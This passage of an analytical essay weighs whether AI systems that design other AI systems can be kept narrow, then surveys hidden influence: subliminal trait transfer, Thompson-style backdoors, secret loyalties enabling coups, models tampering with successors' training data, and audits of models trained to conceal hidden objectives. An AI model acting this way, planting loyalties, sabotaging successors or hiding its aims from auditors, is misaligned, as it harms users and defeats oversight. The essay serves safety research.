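| When to do the sorting | At least 2 | 1 |

Parnas admits that the program is too small to need modules, since a good programmer could write it in a week or two. He also warns that his method usually makes programs slower if engineers build the modules in the ordinary way.

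The eight steps in making a fraud detector also divide the work by step, so the same problem can arise. Suppose the bank decides that a payment counts as fraud if a thief tricked the customer into making it herself. The people or services that label payments, train the detector, test it and monitor it must all take account of the new definition. Under Parnas's rule, one group would be responsible for the definition and would tell everyone else only whether a given payment is fraud. An AI designer could use those answers without knowing any banking law.

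This is a good way to keep a designer narrow, but it works only for questions somebody anticipated. The group could label every payment correctly and still have no way to tell the designer that thieves have started recruiting students to move money. Parnas notes that people must settle the decisions that affect several modules before the separate work can begin. Whoever settles them for the bank needs to understand much of the job, as the writer of a specification does.

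### Nearly decomposable systems

Whether good boundaries exist also depends on the problem. In 1962 Herbert Simon gave a general account of systems that divide well, which he called nearly decomposable. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between its rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room will nearly match after a few hours, but the rooms may take days to match one another. For the first few hours, someone can study each room almost in isolation. Over several days the rooms affect one another, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track them.

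Part of the bank's work is divided between the office that investigates alarms and the designer. The office needs to know how many alarms will arrive each day, and the designer needs to know how many the office can handle, but neither has to understand how the other works.

Simon also showed how much work dividing a problem can save. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, has 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar trying them blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can solve the dials one at a time, in about 10 × 50 = 500 attempts. The saving depends on the click, which lets him confirm each dial before he has finished the others. An AI designer can check its work in a similar way when it speeds up a training program, by timing the result, but it gets no such signal when it chooses a threshold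 that will drive customers away a year later.

Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common, since most things are only weakly connected with most other things. If so, most facts about the world won't matter to a given design. But he made an exception for economies, where most industries deal mainly with a few others but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. The fraud detector's customers are a similar exception, because they affect the labels, the threshold, the staffing and the monitoring. Simon also allowed that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems that don't divide this way.

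### Drexler's bounded services

In Drexler's scheme, separate services interpret the client's wishes, propose designs and test them. They save useful designs in a library for later jobs, and experience with the products in use informs the next round of design. The service that trains a detector will have no information about the bank's customers unless another service supplies it.

Drexler's largest example is a cure for cancer. The AI researcher Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system given this task might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that the work would be divided among separate services. Some would model cells or carry out experiments, and others would manage projects and compare proposals. Patients, doctors, regulators and legislatures would keep their roles. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight of experiments on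 patients, so he treats that oversight as part of the task. No service would need a definition of human welfare, because people would make the decisions that depend on one.

This argument is persuasive for medicine, where hospitals, ethics committees and regulators already exist to divide the work, but a new kind of product may have no such institutions. Drexler himself says that the standards for acceptable behaviour may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

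### Whether divided systems can compete

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo accepts that a general AI might have modules inside it, but he objects to requiring that people specify the modules, or even understand them. Like Shah, he points to the success of systems that learn a whole job at once. He thinks they succeed because people aren't clever enough to work out the best divisions. But Drexler's scheme requires each service to have a known task. Without that condition, Ngo says, each lobe of the human brain could count as a service, and the whole would be as dangerous as any other general agent.

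Drexler can accept some of this. He allows a single service to learn its whole task, and he treats the size of the parts as a matter of convenience, since smaller parts make faults easier to locate. But larger parts weaken the case for safety, because a service that learns everything from the bank's first request to the finished detector is the AI designer again.

Ngo also objects that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need to read, plan and reason, it may be more efficient to build one system that does all three and learns new tasks quickly. Drexler answers that developers can supply some abilities from outside. If they give a service an efficient calculator during training, training puts little pressure on it to develop its own arithmetic, and people can see when it uses the calculator. This works for arithmetic, but planning and understanding a client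 are harder to separate from the rest of the job.

Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process to save money. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive, and it may end up with one system instructed to maximise profit. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous, but replies that important strategic decisions are rarely urgent, so an AI that can make excellent decisions can instead offer excellent options for people to choose from. His reply addresses the pressure for speed but not the cost of employing people, and that cost matters more to a small clinic than to a large bank.

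### One general model for many services

Matthew Barnett raised a different problem in 2023, after general language models had become successful. He read Drexler's report as a picture in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task. That is reasonable when training is cheap but very wasteful when it is expensive. In his example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. A general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion more. For n tasks, the totals in billions of dollars are

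separate models: 1,000n
one general model: 999 + n

The totals are equal for one task. For 100 tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion, and the general model costs about $1.1 trillion with all its adaptations. Barnett still expected developers to make specialised versions, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. He thought a translator could be fairly narrow, whereas a model that did a chief executive's job might need to stay very general. But he expected most of these systems to be derived from a few base models, which only a few companies could afford to train.

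In the same year, Drexler looked back at his own report and admitted that language models were unlike anything he had anticipated and weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complicated to build. He still thought his picture fitted. One language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapt it to each role with further training or instructions. In his view, general ability makes it easier to produce specialists. He also pointed out that copies of a model need not communicate or remember earlier jobs.

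He is right that a general model can fill many limited roles, which supports his view that a system with broad knowledge can have a bounded objective. But this doesn't help someone who wants to limit each system's knowledge. If developers use one base model to build separate services that communicate with the bank, train the detector and test it, all three services may still have knowledge of thieves, customers and banking law.

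A common origin can also weaken the checks between services. Suppose the design service and the testing service would each overlook 10 per cent of all serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of serious faults get past both. If they overlook the same faults because they share a base model, 10 per cent get past both. Different training and instructions may reduce the overlap, but the bank would have to measure by how much.

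### How agents divided a job in 2026

Agents shared the work of AI development in two well-documented attempts at delegation on Singularity-Bench. When GPT-6.1 Sol used helpers to build software for running a very large model, the software earned much less than the version it built alone, while Claude Opus 5.5's software earned more with helpers.

In Parnas's terms, before dividing the work, GPT-6.1 Sol had to decide whether to rebuild the software, because that decision affects every other part of the job, but it followed one helper's advice. Its helpers also had no GPUs, so they couldn't measure how their repairs affected the running system. The Opus 5.5 helpers that had GPUs could time their work as they went, much as Simon's burglar could listen for clicks. Both the models and the way they divided the work differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the result was due to the division.

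In both cases a general model coordinated the helpers and was responsible for the whole technical job, though the benchmark didn't require it to understand any customers.

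## Specialised AI systems as carriers of hidden influence

A bank could allow an AI that designs other AI systems to build only fraud detectors, keep it away from live payments and erase its memory after every job. The designer would still affect the bank's customers, because the detectors it builds would act on a million payments a day.

Hidden influence is an effect of a built system that its commissioners did not ask for and cannot readily see. Suppose a detector treats one payment in 10,000 in a way nobody wanted. That makes 36,500 payments a year, yet a test on 3,000 payments has only about a 26 per cent chance of including even one. The cause may be an honest error that the test suite missed, but hidden influence can also come from outside the task altogether:

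| Source of the influence | Who wants the effect | Who must understand the deployment environment |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended transfer of traits | Nobody | Nobody |
| A person who works through the designer | That person | Mainly that person |
| The designer's own aims | The designer | The designer |

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a preference from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

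1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They take a "student" that starts from the same base model and train it on thousands of these lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student in many different wordings to name its favourite animal.

The student model often names the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B. Preferences also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that handle pictures as well as text.

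Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that started from different random weights, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the theorem as showing that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

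A simplified version needs only a little algebra. Let v be the small change in weights that made the teacher love owls. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's answers to the number questions shift when its weights change slightly. The teacher's answers then shift by about Jv. If training reduces the squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's, the student's first step is

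Δ = η Jᵀ(Jv)

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

v · Δ = η ‖Jv‖²

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the questions are about.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a toy model with two weights, a and b, both 0. The model's answer to a number question is a + 2b, and its liking for owls is 3a. Training the teacher to like owls raises its a to 0.1. Its liking for owls becomes 0.3 and, as a side effect, its number answer becomes 0.1. The student trains only to give the number answer 0.1. Training changes b twice as fast as a, because b affects the answer twice as much, and the student ends with a = 0.02 and b = 0.04. Its liking for owls is now 0.06, a fifth of the teacher's, although its training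 included nothing about owls. In a model that started from different weights, the liking for owls might be −3a, and the same training would reduce it.

The theorem covers small changes and doesn't say how large the effect will be. Nor does it rule out transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues looked for such transfer in small open models whose training history is public. They compared students with control students, whose number lists came from a model without the preference. The table gives their results for models from the Pythia family:

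| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore does not require a shared start, but with number lists it is usually much weaker without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. A shared start gave no consistent advantage in other experiments, where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word instead of from finished text.

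Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. When they trained Qwen students with the model's standard opening instruction, the best set-up produced "wolf" in 50.4 per cent of answers. Without that instruction in the test, the figure fell to 12.9 per cent, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses less computing power because it trains a small addition to the weights.

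Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA. They found that training all the weights can also transfer a preference, though it takes far more data. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when all the weights were trained. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully trained student named the cat 3 per cent of the time, and a student with the smallest LoRA addition named it 87 per cent of the time. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting weights also strengthened the transfer. Developers often use such penalties to prevent unwanted changes, but they could make this problem worse.

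An AI that designs other systems could easily meet the conditions for subliminal learning. Developers make many specialised systems by adapting a general model, and language models already write and select training data. If the designer writes training data for a school tutor built from the same base model, the tutor may acquire the designer's traits even if they appear nowhere in that data. A fraud detector trained from scratch on real payments is much less exposed to this influence. A scan reader that outputs only a score would have no obvious way to express a preference for owls. Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, so they don't show how readily a more serious trait, such as a habit of flattering pupils, would pass into a specialised system.

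The designer can do all this without understanding the deployment environment. In the experiments with next-word probabilities, a Pythia model with 160 million weights, tiny by current standards, passed a preference for bears to related models with up to 2.8 billion. Withholding knowledge of schools from a designer would not stop it from passing on a trait in the same way.

### Influence planted by a person

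In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained how a person can hide a change in other people's software. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it for the machine. Thompson described a compiler that adds a secret entrance to one particular program whenever it translates that program. The compiler also adds the tampering to new versions of itself when it translates them, so someone can inspect the source code of both the program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

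Ken Thompson drew the moral that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). He added that he could have made the point with any program that handles other programs. That would include an AI system that designs other AI systems.

Thompson's compiler only had to recognise two programs, because Thompson himself understood the people who would log in to the computer. Similarly, a dishonest manager who knows how the bank investigates fraud could have an AI designer build a fraud detector that never flags payments to his brother's shop. The designer would only need the shop's identity. A narrow designer is therefore little protection against a person who supplies the missing knowledge, just as an honest client can supply it in a specification.

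*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers a much larger version of this problem. It uses "secret loyalty" for an AI system's hidden tendency to serve one person or small group while appearing to serve its proper users. In one scenario, the head of an AI company orders its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, and it eventually reaches military systems that can carry out a coup.

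How much a loyal system has to understand depends on what it does for its patron. The fraud detector only has to recognise one shop, but an adviser to a government ministry would have to notice which of hundreds of decisions affect its patron, which takes wide knowledge of politics. Specialised systems are therefore better suited to narrow favours than to general loyalty, which is an advantage of the proposal. A patron with access to a thousand specialised systems could still combine many small favours, but somebody would have to plan how.

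Anthropic's sabotage assessments did not cover this danger at first. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) covered only harm caused largely by a model's own actions and left out schemes in which people play the central part. In February 2026, according to NDTV, the company said it expected narrowly targeted bad behaviour, such as that caused by deliberate tampering with training data, to be especially hard to catch.

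Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the report's reasons, which it describes as unsatisfying: tampering without being detected would be difficult, and people are unlikely to want a catastrophe because they act in their own interest. Davidson and colleagues' scenario is a good counterexample to the second reason, because someone who expects to rule a country after a coup may have a strong interest in tampering.

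### Influence the designer aims at

An AI designer that set out to influence the world through its products would also need an aim that extends beyond its present job. It would have to predict who will use the detector, which payments it will screen, which changes to its decisions would serve that aim, and what the bank's staff are likely to check.

Limiting the designer's subject matter helps a great deal to prevent hidden influence. A designer that has seen only anonymous payment records can't tell which refused payment would embarrass a politician or ruin a competitor. But a designer that works without people's help has to predict how customers will react to a refused payment, and it could use the same knowledge to drive particular customers away.

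Influence on later AI systems is an exception, because AI development is the one subject that even a narrow AI designer must know. Such a designer would not need to understand banks or politics to favour successors that share its aims. This is already a practical concern, because AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, both list tampering with future models' training data as a separate way a model could cause serious harm. In two of the eight pathways that the August report considers, a model helps later misaligned models, either through flaws it leaves in code or through their training data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment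 in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February.

According to the forum post, the most important claim behind the August rating is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to intentionally undermine oversight without leaving evidence the company would notice. If this claim is false, the lack of evidence of secret sabotage is much less reassuring. Anthropic has seen misaligned behaviour, but interprets it as models trying to do their assigned tasks well. It also thinks that, at present, a model would have to get too many things right to cause a catastrophe.

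The post calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy", though it welcomes the attempt to set them out formally. One of the arguments, made by Anthropic, is that a model would not become misaligned in a wide range of situations unless someone trained it to be. Anthropic has been less confident of this since AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Anthropic expects that a model causing harm during internal work would probably try many times, and that the company would detect at least one attempt and deal with the problem. To use invented figures, if the company detects 5 per cent of attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of detecting at least one in 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but only a 5 per cent chance if there is a single attempt. This argument is therefore weaker for a designer's products, because a designer has to alter a detector only once for the change to apply to every payment.

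### Small systems, retraining and proof

People can check a system directly if it is small enough to read. For example, a bank's fraud detector might consist of 20 rules that each raise or lower a payment's score. A rule that subtracts 50 points for one shop would be obvious, whether a person, the designer or an accident of training put it there.

A reader can still miss a rule's effect. Adding points for payments made after midnight may seem sensible to someone who doesn't realise that it will mostly affect night-shift workers. Many useful systems also can't be this simple. Nobody knows how to write 20 readable rules for recognising eye disease in a photograph or explaining fractions to a child, so this reply doesn't cover scan readers or tutors.

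Independent retraining could help with larger systems. David A. Wheeler's doctoral thesis, which a note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture appears to mention, developed a related countermeasure for compilers. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should be identical to it.

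A bank could ask another company to retrain its detector from the same data with a different designer, then use the new detector instead of the original. It could not expect the two to match exactly, since even training runs without tampering produce different networks, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 image classifiers. Replacing the detector would remove anything the first designer had put directly into the weights or the training program, but not an influence contained in the data, so someone would have to audit the data first.

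Auditing data is difficult even when the data are ordinary text. In experiments on "phantom transfer", a teacher model with a preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. Researchers then remove every answer that refers to the thing it prefers, with the help of a language model told to flag even subtle signs. A student model trained on the remaining answers still acquires the preference, sometimes even when the two models belong to different families. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often find slight traces of the preference in these answers, which may explain how it passes between families.

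Finding a trace in an experiment is easier than cleaning a dataset reliably. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) reports that none of the defences previously tested on such data could reliably detect or remove the bias, even when the defender knew what to look for. Jürß and Liò tried to identify the topic of the bias by comparing the meaning of the suspect answers with that of clean ones. This method scored 0.83 when they knew which teacher model had written the data and 0.46 when they did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An auditor who learns that a dataset is biased towards a certain country can at least reject it.

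Changing the base model is a useful precaution against unintended transfer, because transfer was much weaker between different Pythia models. It offers less protection if the training uses next-word probabilities or ordinary text, because preferences can transfer between model families in both cases.

A proof that a system meets its specification covers only the properties written in it. If the bank required that a payment's score never depend on the shop's name, a proof of this would rule out favouring the manager's brother's shop by name, but the system could still be lenient towards every shop in his street. The people commissioning a system have to think of each kind of hidden influence before they can write a specification that excludes it.

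### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditors can also search a finished system for aims that nobody has specified. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving a language model a hidden objective and asking other people to find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the design and repeat it on another model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

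The hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks's group first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors. According to the documents, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate and to answers that ended with a film recommendation. Further training taught the model to exploit these errors and then to conceal this. The researchers left a few of the errors out of the later training, but in the replication the model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

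Four teams then investigated the original model without being told its objective, and three of them found it. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data. The result is encouraging for the proposal, because a company that commissions a specialised system can insist on access to both. But with only four teams, the success rate is very uncertain.

Later work suggests that success depends heavily on the model and on the auditors' tools. In the replication, the model almost never revealed its objective after being trained to conceal it. Two questioning techniques had drawn out information about the errors in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples from the original model, but they essentially failed on the replication. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared when it exploited the errors, but they didn't test whether this would have led an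 auditor to the objective.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI auditors played the original game. A single auditor succeeded 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it became fixed on an early idea. Combining the findings of many auditors raised the rate to 42 per cent. Winning depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings.

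*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested AI auditors on 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country. An auditor succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Auditors succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, in which another model generated many varied openings for the audited model to continue. With that tool, they succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it from examples.

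If 100 of the 10,000 specialised systems in an economy carried some hidden behaviour, an audit that finds 58 per cent of such cases would miss 42 of them. The AuditBench auditors used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards, so a stronger model might miss fewer. But auditors in auditing games know that there is something to find, which a hospital's auditor would not know.

Systems that don't try to hide their aims are easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an AI auditor correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their aims, so the result is only weak evidence that an audit would catch a carefully hidden loyalty.

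Testing also has a theoretical limit. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find some kinds of planted behaviour.

Most of these audits examined general language models, which can answer an auditor's questions. The best tool in AuditBench works only on models that produce text. A fraud detector produces only scores, so its auditors would have to study its weights, training data and decisions. Its narrow task leaves fewer places to look, but if auditors notice that it never stops payments to one shop, they must still find out whether the shop is honest, well protected against fraud, or favoured because a relative of the manager owns it.
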